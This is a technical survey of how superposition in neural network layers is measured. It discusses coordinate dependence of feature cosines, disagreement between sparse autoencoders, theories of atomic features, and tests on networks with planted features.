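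Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix V. For any invertible matrix G, replacing h with Gh and V with VG⁻¹ leaves Vh unchanged, so the network computes the same function. But the feature directions change from W to GW, and the table of overlaps changes from WᵀW to WᵀGᵀGW. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) concludes that cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates and isn't an intrinsic property of what the network learned.

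If G is a rotation, GᵀG is the identity matrix and the overlaps stay the same. Other choices of G can remove the overlaps. For example, the feature directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.866) are 60 degrees apart. Their cosine is ½, and each feature has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8. The map G that sends (a, b) to (a − 0.577b, 1.155b) leaves w₁ in place and moves w₂ to (0, 1). The directions are now orthogonal and both dimensionalities are 1, but the network's outputs have not changed.

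A third feature with direction w₃ = (−0.5, 0.866) has cosines of −½ and ½ with w₁ and w₂. The same map sends w₃ to (−1, 1) and changes these cosines to −0.71 and 0.71, so removing the overlap between w₁ and w₂ enlarges the other two. No map can remove all three overlaps, because a plane cannot contain three mutually orthogonal directions. By the Welch bound, three directions in a plane have a coherence of at least ½, and the original coordinates already achieve this minimum.

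In the original coordinates, each of the three features has a dimensionality of ⅔. After the map, their dimensionalities are ½, ½ and ⅔. The alternative capacity that Scherlis and colleagues proposed, wᵢᵀK⁻¹wᵢ, is ⅔ for every feature both before and after the map.

| Measure | Rotation | Rescaling single neurons | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/m, for a given list of features | Same | Same | Same |
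| Rank of the activations | Same | Same | Same |
| Variance that the best linear readout explains | Same | Same | Same |
| Cosines, coherence, total squared overlap | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Feature dimensionality Dᵢ | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Participation ratio and effective rank of the activations | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Effective features F, for the best possible SAE | Same | Changes | Changes |
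| How mixed the neurons are | Changes | Same | Changes |

Linear recoverability does not change because a linear decoder can first undo G. The same holds for any decoder that begins with a freely chosen linear map. The packing degree of Shi and colleagues is an exception only because it also requires the features to overlap. F changes because an SAE minimises squared error, which gives more weight to the dimensions that G stretches.

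No invertible map changes n/m, but padding the activations with extra dimensions lowers it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can rotate a transformer's residual stream into a wider space without changing the model's function. Doubling the width this way halves n/m. Dividing n by the rank of the activations instead of the width would avoid this.

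Cain measured how much cosines can move in practice by inserting invertible maps into small image classifiers and correcting the final layer to compensate. The cosines were between the activation vectors of different inputs, but the same map acts on feature directions. In a network for handwritten digits, the average cosine changed by 0.13, and in one for small photographs by 0.05, while every prediction stayed the same. With a map that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, 37% of the photographs had a different nearest neighbour. (Cain also reports that about 28% of the ten nearest neighbours changed in the digits network. The figure behind this is a Jaccard overlap of 0.72, which corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten, so the change was closer to 16%.)

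### Where the architecture fixes the angles

Cain could insert any invertible map because the next step was linear. A network's nonlinearities and normalisation layers allow fewer such maps. Theus and colleagues classify the components of a transformer by which maps they allow. Inside an attention head, the value vectors pass only through linear maps, so any invertible map is allowed. A smooth nonlinearity such as GELU, which acts on each neuron separately, allows only maps that reorder the neurons.

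ReLU is less restrictive, because ReLU(ch) = c·ReLU(h) for any positive c. The allowed maps reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive factor. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) attributes this result to Godfrey and colleagues, and *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives the calculation for ReLU and other nonlinearities. Rescaling one neuron is enough to change cosines, so the angles are still not fixed even though ReLU rules out rotations.

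In the residual stream, normalisation constrains the choice of basis. RMSNorm divides each activation vector by its root-mean-square size, which no rotation changes, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains are left in place and differ between coordinates, the only rotations or reflections allowed are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. Multiplying the gains into the next layer's weights makes all rotations possible again. LayerNorm also subtracts the average coordinate, so it allows only reorderings and a sign flip of the whole vector, unless one rewrites the weights here too. In Sweeney's tests on seven models, allowed changes altered the outputs by at most 0.00013, while flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, altered them by 105.8.

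| Activations | Changes that the architecture allows | Are cosines fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors in an attention head | Any invertible map | No |
| Neurons after a ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | No |
| Neurons after a GELU | Reordering | Yes |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Reordering and sign flips, or any rotation after rewriting the weights | Yes |

Overlap statistics are therefore best justified in the residual stream and in GELU layers. But overlap in the residual stream is still ambiguous, because each later layer applies its own gains to the stream. Gains of 2 and 1 have the same effect as doubling the first neuron in the earlier rotated example, which changed a cosine from 0 to −0.6. Reports of overlap should state whether it was measured before or after the gains were applied.

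### Whitening as a standard

If the architecture doesn't determine the angles between features, one can convert every layer to standard coordinates before measuring. Cain suggests whitening, which multiplies the activations by Σ^(−½), where Σ is their covariance matrix. The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Applying an invertible linear map before whitening only rotates the result, so the cosines between features stay the same.

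Whitening also connects the two versions of capacity. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, Σ equals K = WWᵀ. After whitening, the feature directions satisfy WWᵀ = I, so the denominator of Dᵢ is 1 for every feature and Dᵢ becomes wᵢᵀK⁻¹wᵢ. Since Dᵢ can't exceed this value in any coordinates, whitening gives each feature the largest dimensionality that any change of coordinates could.

The standard has drawbacks. The participation ratio of whitened activations is always m, so it is uninformative. Whitening also amplifies directions with little variance, which may contain mostly noise. In Cain's digits network, the eigenvalues of Σ ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. Because Σ depends on the inputs, two datasets can also give different angles for the same weights.

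### One set of activations, several values of n

Even in fixed coordinates, n depends on which properties one lists. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use coloured shapes as an example. There are three colours and three shapes, and every input shows one shape in one colour. Suppose a layer with six dimensions gives each of the six values its own orthogonal direction of length one. The activation for a blue square is then the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square". At least three lists of features describe these activations exactly:

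| List of features | n | n/m | Active per input | Largest overlap | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, each with three dimensions | 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 0 | Not defined |
| Six single values | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Nine coloured shapes | 9 | 1.5 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The layer is in superposition under the last list but not under the others. In the last list, "blue square" overlaps with the two other blue shapes and the two other squares, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 4 × ¼) = ½. Counting readable features doesn't resolve this disagreement, because a ReLU readout can recover all 15 properties in the last two lists, or 2.5 per dimension. It can detect a blue square, for example, by adding the readings for "blue" and "square" and subtracting 1.

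An SAE's sparsity penalty favours the nine coloured shapes, for the same reason it causes absorption, while a limit on the dictionary width favours the six values. The features an SAE learns therefore depend partly on the balance between the penalty and the limit in training.

### Evidence against a canonical list

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features don't break down into smaller ones). A fixed n would require something like a canonical set, and existing SAEs fall short on all three criteria.

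The evidence on uniqueness comes from repeated training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On a layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents each shared 30%.

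Training more SAEs didn't make the differences disappear. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That makes about 103,000 latents that occur in only one SAE, plus at least 21,000 that occur in several. Pooling the nine dictionaries would therefore give an estimate of n at least 3.8 times as high as using one dictionary, from the same activations. Many of the unshared latents had clear interpretations, so one can't simply dismiss them as noise.

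How unstable the latents are depends on the SAE and on the matching rule. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on GPT-2, and a more lenient rule that counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if its decoder cosine with some latent there was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. In SAEs with 64 active latents per input, 52% of latents reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. For ReLU SAEs with about as many active latents, the figures were 81% and 0.3%, but these SAEs explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the former. More training made latents more stable up to a point, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

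The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, and removing them did little damage to the reconstruction. As a group they spanned nearly the same subspace in every run, which suggests that different SAEs choose different directions within it. The paper reproduces this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lie in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 reliably, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This experiment had a true list of features, so disagreement between seeds doesn't prove that a network lacks one, but it does mean that a single SAE can't be relied on to find it. The number of latents could also be stable across seeds even if their directions are not.

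Leask and colleagues took latents from a wide SAE and added them one at a time to a narrower SAE trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If a latent's cosine similarity with every latent in the narrow SAE was below 0.7, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, because it supplied something new. Otherwise, adding it usually made the reconstruction worse, because it duplicated what was already there. In a comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the wider SAE's latents fell below the threshold. The other 879 therefore mostly covered what the narrow SAE had covered with 768.

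To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The researchers also gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to pick out that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

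GPT-2's layer has 768 dimensions, so the SAE has 64 latents per dimension and the meta-SAE has three meta-latents per dimension. Neither ratio is clearly the right measure of superposition. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the latents' directions, so its 2,304 meta-latents can't fully replace the larger dictionary. For example, a latent for Einstein may contain something specific to Einstein as well as the components it shares with other latents.

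### Each SAE design assumes a geometry

Some disagreements between SAEs come from their design rather than from chance. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes which arrangements of concepts each design can represent with one latent per concept. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. JumpReLU latents add a learned threshold but have the same limitation. A TopK latent is active in a set of pyramids that extend from the origin, which allows more varied boundaries. However, a TopK SAE activates the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

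Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in a plane, treating each cluster as a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent activates on all of a concept's points and no others, and lower otherwise. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most about 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate. SpaDE, their own design, which activates latents by distance from learned points, scored 1 on both, though it may have divided one cluster into two.

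In another experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension. The feature count in this experiment also depends heavily on what counts as one feature. The space has 0.04 features per dimension if each cluster is one feature, but if each dimension of a cluster is one feature, it has 238 features, or 1.9 per dimension, and is in superposition.

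*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* contrasts methods that treat concepts as directions with methods that treat them as points. If two concepts are points at different distances along the same ray from the origin, their cosine similarity is 1, so no measure based on angles can distinguish them from a single concept with two intensities.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a unique list can exist despite all this variation. Their theory starts from the linear model h = Wx, where x has no negative entries and at most k nonzero ones, and adds three conditions:

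- The equation holds exactly for every input.
- Different sparse feature vectors stay distinguishable. For some fixed γ above zero, the length of Wv is at least γ times the length of v, for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries.
- The features are rich. Every set of k features occurs together, in such varied strengths that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the cases.

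Under these conditions, they prove that any list with the same n and k can differ from the original only in order. A list with fewer than n features must use at least 2k active features on some inputs. Longer lists are possible, but no list can use fewer than k active features per input.

In the coloured shapes example, "red" and "blue" never occur together and the strengths never vary, so the six values aren't rich. The list of nine coloured shapes can therefore describe the same activations with one active feature instead of two. If colour and shape varied independently in strength, one latent for each coloured shape would no longer be enough.

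In this theory n doesn't depend on the coordinates. An invertible map G turns h = Wx into Gh = (GW)x, which has the same feature values x, and the distinguishability condition still holds with a different γ. Choosing the list of features is therefore a separate problem from choosing the coordinates in theory, but in practice an SAE's squared error and the cosine threshold for matching latents still depend on the coordinates.

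A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small. It assumes that every input has exactly k active features, that their strengths vary smoothly, and that no feature is almost always accompanied by another. A dictionary of width D whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible then recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (total frequency of all features after the D most common)

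where pᵢ is the feature's own frequency and C is a constant. Wider dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the number of features the guarantee covers grows as D^(1−1/α), where D is the number of latents. For α = 2 and 131,072 latents, this is about 360, multiplied by an unknown constant. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, α is 1 and the number doesn't grow as a power of D. Peng and colleagues recovered a far larger share of the features in simulations than the guarantee covers, so the principle may hold well beyond what they proved.

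### Tests on dictionaries of different widths

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 dimensions) and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (4,096 dimensions), two embedding models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and allowed more active latents in the wider SAEs.

The first prediction was that latents in a narrow SAE should have counterparts in all wider ones. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five wider SAEs. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by the texts that activate them, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

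The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different data will share the features that are common in both datasets. Pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on different text datasets, shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, matched in at most 15% of cases and usually in almost none. The overlap between SAEs therefore doesn't simply reflect a similar spread of variance in the datasets.

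The third test covered broad features and their narrower versions, such as words beginning with "a" and words beginning with "ab". On three such hierarchies, the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents detected both levels best. The latent for initial "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. But this dip disappeared when the narrow SAEs could use as many active latents as the widest ones, so excessive sparsity rather than width may have caused it.

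The atomic theory may be compatible with the meta-SAE results. Peng and colleagues regard compound latents as "molecules" that form when an SAE has too few latents or too few active at once. Leask and colleagues widened their GPT-2 dictionaries from 6,144 latents to 98,304, but the number of active latents stayed at about 43. Under the atomic theory, such SAEs should still produce compounds. Training a meta-SAE on a wide dictionary with more active latents would test this explanation.

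Overlap statistics would also change with the feature basis. The typical cosine between Gemini latents for different two-letter beginnings starting with "a" was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. Features in the same activations can appear to overlap substantially or almost not at all, depending on the SAE.

For a broad feature that is always active with its narrower version, even the ideal theory leaves the overlap undetermined. If the directions are w₁ for the broad feature and w₂ for the narrow one, then for any λ above zero

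x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ = (x₁ + λx₂)w₁ + x₂(w₂ − λw₁)

Both sides have the same two features, active on the same inputs. If w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal and of length one, choosing λ = 1 changes the cosine between the two feature directions from 0 to −0.71. The number of features stays the same in this case, but the angle between their directions depends on convention.

### From persistent latents to a count

The experiments test the theory's consequences but not its premises. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations are exact sums of sparse features, or measured γ for a real layer, which would require knowing W. Richness can't hold literally, because it requires contradictory features, such as "entirely in French" and "entirely in Korean", to occur together. Also, if k is at least 2, no finite set of texts is rich, because each text lies on one line through the origin, so finitely many lines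 contain them all. A version of the theorem that tolerates errors and missing combinations would be more relevant to real networks.

Latents could also persist for other reasons. A common compound might reappear at every width because it is useful for reconstruction. All the SAEs used the TopK design, so they shared its assumptions about geometry. Peng and colleagues leave the residual streams of language models to later work, although most SAE-based estimates of superposition come from those streams.

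Persistence doesn't determine the number of features, n. About 2,970 Gemini latents and 2,840 Nemotron latents persist from the SAEs with 4,096 latents, or 0.97 and 0.69 per dimension. Both ratios are below one, so we can't conclude from these counts alone that there are more features than dimensions. The theory predicts that the persistent set keeps growing with the dictionary until it includes every feature, and Peng and colleagues describe the total number of features as unknown and probably very large.

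Comparing the two models gives a stronger lower bound. About 11,000 latents in the widest Gemini SAE can be matched one-to-one with latents in the widest Nemotron SAE at an activation correlation of at least 0.7. That is 3.6 per Gemini dimension and 2.7 per Nemotron dimension. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the number to 27,000, or 8.8 and 6.6 per dimension. Latents that respond to the same texts in separately trained models are unlikely to be accidents of one SAE's starting weights. However, because both SAEs learned from the same texts, they could still have split broader features in the same way.

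## Tests on networks and data with planted features

Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model, so researchers test their methods on systems with planted features: synthetic activations, small networks trained on synthetic inputs, and networks whose weights come from a hand-written program.

In a fair test of a method for counting features, the tester varies the true number of features while keeping the layer's width and the features' sparsity fixed. Someone who doesn't know the true number then estimates it. The tester should compare the estimates with the true numbers directly as well as checking their correlation, because estimates can correlate perfectly with the true numbers and still be wrong. For example, if layers with 10, 20 and 40 features get estimates of 110, 120 and 140, every estimate is 100 too high. If each layer has 50 dimensions, all three estimates would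 wrongly indicate superposition. The test should therefore include layers with fewer features than dimensions. It should also include features that differ in how often they are active, since features in real networks do.

### A toy test that varied only the sparsity

Bereska and colleagues validated ψ, their number of effective features per neuron, on 100 toy models of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each model compressed 20 features into five neurons, and the features' importance fell as in the original run. Sparsity ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across the models. For each model, they recorded 10,000 activation vectors, trained an SAE with 40 latents and an L1 penalty of 0.1, and computed ψ from the latents' activations. These values correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

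However, the reference values came from the toy models' weights, not from an independent count of features. When Bereska and colleagues applied the entropy measure and the Frobenius measure directly to those weights, both reached a correlation of 0.99. The correlation of 0.94 therefore shows that little is lost by using an SAE, but it doesn't show that the formula gives the number of represented features. An independent count would have been easy to add, because feature vectors in such models tend to have lengths near 0 or 1 and one could count those longer than ½.

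All 100 models also had the same number of planted features, 20. Only the sparsity changed, and it affects how many of those features a model represents. Any quantity that rises with sparsity would have correlated with the reference values, even the share of zeros in the input, which can be computed without measuring the layer. In a further test, Bereska and colleagues varied the number of input features from 8 to 32, but they checked whether the correlation held at each size, not whether ψ rose with the number of features. Because every feature was active equally often, the test also left out the uneven activity that makes ψ fall below the number of features per dimension.

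The Frobenius measure failed when applied to the SAEs' weights. It gave values of 0.1 to 0.7, where Bereska and colleagues expected 1 to 4. They attribute this to the L1 penalty, but the values are suspiciously low. Their SAEs use the same vectors in the encoder and the decoder. Such an SAE can accurately reconstruct activations along five orthogonal directions only if the squared lengths of its vectors add up to at least 5, which makes the measure at least 1. Either the SAEs shrank the activations severely, or the calculation divided by the 40 latents instead of the five neurons. Dividing by five would change the range to 0.8 to 5.6, much closer to the expected one, although the relationship with the reference values would still not be linear.

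### Compiled programs that never entered superposition

Tracr is a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the network's computation is known in advance. Bereska and colleagues used it to compile two programs, one that reverses sequences and one that sorts them. Both handle sequences of up to five symbols from a vocabulary of five. The compiled reversal program has 45 dimensions. They added a learned compression of the form ReLU(WᵀWx), as in the toy model, and narrowed the layer step by step.

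F settled at about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, and transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks gave the same values. For reversal, ψ was about 0.3 at the full 45 dimensions and rose towards 1 as the layer narrowed, but did not exceed it. Once the width fell below F, F shrank with it, and the network's performance got worse and then collapsed.

Bereska and colleagues had hoped to use these programs to validate the measure at many levels of superposition. They suspect that no superposition appeared because the features aren't sparse, as reversing or sorting a sequence needs much the same features on every input. They regard the result as indirect evidence that F detects real capacity limits.

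The evidence is weak, because a spectral count such as effective rank could behave the same way. Effective rank can stay constant while a layer is wider than it needs to be, and it has to fall once the layer becomes too narrow, since it can't exceed the width. An experiment in which n never exceeds m can't distinguish F from a measure that misses superposition. The agreement between F and the width at which performance starts to drop is more useful, because performance doesn't depend on the SAE. It suggests that F has roughly the right scale in a small, dense problem.

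### Finding the planted directions

Most other tests with planted features measure whether an SAE finds the right directions, not the right number of features. The usual score takes, for each planted feature, the largest cosine similarity between its direction and that of any latent. Korznikov and colleagues credit this score to a 2022 report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. Sharkey and colleagues also tried to find the number of planted features by matching dictionaries of different sizes. Peng and colleagues later did the same for embedding models, where there was no planted number to compare with.

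A network may not represent every feature planted in its data, so the planted number isn't always the right answer. Bal trained a toy model with eight dimensions on 32 features. Each feature was zero on 95% of inputs and less important than the one before. The model represented 22 features and dropped the other ten, so a correct measure should give 22/8 = 2.75 features per dimension, not 32/8 = 4.

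Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on this model's activations and counted a represented feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign:

| SAE | Active latents per input | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
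| L1 penalty of 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1 penalty of 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |

Within each design, the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error recovered the fewest features, so choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error would have picked the worst one for counting features. Only about 22 × 0.05 = 1.1 represented features are active on an average input. Thirteen latents are more than enough to build any vector in eight dimensions, so an SAE that can use that many at once can reconstruct the input without finding the features.

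The recovery score ignores signs, so a feature can count as recovered even when the SAE has no working detector for it. When two features point in opposite directions, one latent can match both, although a latent with a ReLU can fire for only one of them. Bal found that the matching latent never fired when the feature was present for 2 of the 22 recovered features in a good SAE, and for 17 of 22 in a poor one.

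Even a dictionary with exactly the right directions can give the wrong activations. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* with three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. If their values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the plain readouts are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The ReLU changes the −0.3 to 0, so two of the three active features are missing from the activations. All three latents would still be live over a large sample, so the live count would be right, but the distorted activations would change the shares that determine F.

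Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when features are so sparse that almost no input has two of them active. Their proof assumes that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. At most 2m nonzero vectors in m dimensions can meet that condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover layers with more than two features per dimension. They also prove that the solution is unique, but only if the SAE has exactly n latents, so the result can't help to find n.

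Without a sparsity penalty, a ReLU SAE with 2m latents can reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by placing two opposite latents along each axis. This contradicts a broader claim in the same paper, whose analysis leaves out the penalty. Cui and colleagues state that planted directions forming opposite pairs or regular polygons minimise the reconstruction error at any sparsity, provided the SAE has at least n latents. The three latents of the triangle don't reconstruct every vector perfectly, since in the example above they return (0, 0.3) when the activation vector is (0.17, 0.3). Counting the latents of an SAE that reconstructs perfectly can therefore give two per dimension, whatever the planted features are.

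### Thousands of features

Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier synthetic tests typically planted about two features per dimension, while SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They therefore planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with random directions and about 20 features active on each input. They tested four SAE designs, each with the correct width (3,200) and the correct number of active latents.

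In the version where all features were equally frequent, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs instead of on each input, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. Ordinary TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on every input leaves less room for other solutions. In a version with frequencies spread over more than four orders of magnitude, TopK recovered 43% of the features, mostly the frequent ones, while the other designs recovered 7 to 9%.

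This setting is harsh because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference on a plain readout is around √(20/100) = 0.45, compared with a typical feature strength of 1. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder. That is plausible for correlated features, which their data lacked, but a language model's layers are also much wider, which reduces interference. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the features could be recovered when they were equally frequent, so the other designs failed because of how they were built or trained.

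The benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is more realistic in both respects. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension, with 34 active on an average input. Some features are active much more often than others, and 10,880 of the features form trees in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. The interference on a plain readout is about √(34/768) = 0.21 of a typical feature's strength.

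Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an SAE width of 4,096, because they think SAEs for language models are always narrower than the true number of features. A live count therefore can't exceed 5.3 per dimension, a quarter of the correct answer. They score the dictionary in two ways:

- Recovery pairs each latent with a different planted feature so as to make the absolute cosines as large as possible overall, and then averages them.
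- Uniqueness finds the closest planted feature for each latent and divides the number of different features found by the number of latents.

Uniqueness times the number of latents is close to a feature count, because it counts each feature that the latents point towards only once. But uniqueness has no minimum cosine, so even a useless latent has a closest feature, and a high uniqueness is meaningless without a high recovery score. For example, if 4,096 random directions were each closest to a random one of the 16,384 features, they would cover about 3,620 different features, for a uniqueness of 0.88, but their recovery score would be only about 0.15.

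None of the designs recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of nested dictionaries, produced the best latents but reconstructed their inputs poorly. When used to detect individual features, their latents reached an average F1 score of at most about 0.88, while probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

In another experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features and narrowed the layer from 1,536 dimensions to 256, which raised the true number of features per dimension from 11 to 64. Most SAEs explained less variance in the narrower layers. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, explained more variance but recovered the features less well. This experiment could have tested a measure of superposition, because it varied the quantity that such a measure should track. However,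 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored the dictionaries and didn't estimate the number of features.

Standard SAE benchmarks don't reliably identify the better dictionaries either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same synthetic data, with recovery scores from 0.56 to 0.79. A common benchmark trains a probe on a few latents and measures how well it detects a concept. When the concept was a single planted feature and the probe used up to 16 latents, probes on nearly all of the SAEs were over 99% accurate, so the benchmark could hardly separate them. Another benchmark, which removes a misleading correlation by switching latents off, was also run on a perfect SAE, whose latents were the planted features with exactly the right activations. It ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Any proposed measure of superposition should have to pass the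 same check on a perfect dictionary.

### Right counts from wrong directions

A count can be right even when almost every direction is wrong. In the test with equally frequent features, Korznikov and colleagues gave the BatchTopK SAE 3,200 latents, one for each planted feature, and it recovered three features. If all its latents were live, the live count would have been exactly right, but only because the width had been set to match the number of planted features.

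Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE for the language model Gemma 2, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. Accuracy on the probing benchmark was 0.857, compared with 0.858 before, and the score for how well a language model could describe the latents stayed at 0.790. Only benchmarks that use the decoder got worse. For example, the score on a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The live count and F also use only the latents' activations, so shuffling the decoder can't change them, and neither can be evidence that an SAE has found the network's features.

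The converse failure occurs too. Take the version of the 3,200-feature test with unequal frequencies, and suppose that a perfect SAE has one latent for every feature. The frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2, and all features have the same distribution of strengths when active. Each latent's share of the activation is then proportional to its feature's frequency, which gives

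F ≈ 880 and ψ ≈ 8.8

although the layer has 32 features per dimension. Suppose instead that the SAE finds only the most frequent 43% of features, roughly what TopK achieved, and has no other active latents. F drops only to about 815. The SAE has missed more than 1,800 features, but F has changed by just 7%.

F could therefore be fairly stable even when a dictionary is incomplete, but it can't reveal how many rare features a layer has.

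None of these studies both varied the number of features and estimated it without using the true value. Korznikov and colleagues set the SAE's width to the true number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommended a fixed width, which Chanin also used, and Bal used 128 latents throughout the comparison above. The researchers were testing whether SAEs recover features, which did not require estimating how many there were.

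The missing experiment would be simple. One could generate data in 100 dimensions with 20 active features per input, vary the number of planted features, n, from 50 to 3,200, and train SAEs of the same large width on each dataset. If the SAEs find the features, the counts should rise with n. If they spread their latents over the space instead, the counts should depend mostly on the SAE's width and hardly on n.

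### Random networks and random dictionaries

Negative controls apply a measure where there are no learned features to find. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs extract features even from randomly initialised transformers. This is a reason for caution in interpreting latents as things the network has learned, but it isn't obvious what value a measure of superposition should give on such a network.

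An untrained transformer the size of GPT-2 gives each of about 50,000 tokens its own random direction in 768 dimensions. Tokens are sparse properties of the input, so by the definition used here the first layer can be in superposition before any training. The correct value for an untrained network is therefore not necessarily zero, or even one feature per dimension. A random network with the same architecture and inputs is best used as a baseline. If a trained network has the same ψ as its random counterpart, the value is not evidence that training produced superposition.

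Random noise is a stricter control. Suppose the activations are independent Gaussian values with the same variance in all m dimensions. There are no sparse features, and even a generous count would give only one feature per dimension. Now suppose an SAE's encoder has D random directions of equal length, all with the same offset. By symmetry, each latent has the same expected activation, so all the shares are equal and F = D. Bereska and colleagues usually use four latents per neuron, which would give ψ = 4 here. A trained SAE might use its latents less evenly, but nothing in the formula for ψ prevents this error.

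Korznikov and colleagues tested partly random dictionaries on a real network. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma 2 with 2,304 dimensions, and for comparison froze either the decoder or the encoder at its random starting values. Their dead-latent rates make it possible to calculate the live count for each version. The table gives explained variance for the BatchTopK design:

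| Frozen part | Explained variance | Dead latents | Live latents per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.1% | 32.0 |
| Decoder | 0.57 | 0.5% | 31.8 |
| Encoder | 0.48 | 1% | 31.7 |

The live count is practically the same for a trained dictionary, a dictionary with random directions, and a dictionary whose latents respond to random directions. It reflects the experimenters' choice of 32 latents per dimension. The count therefore can't support a claim about the network at this dictionary width, though it might be informative in a much wider dictionary that leaves many latents dead.

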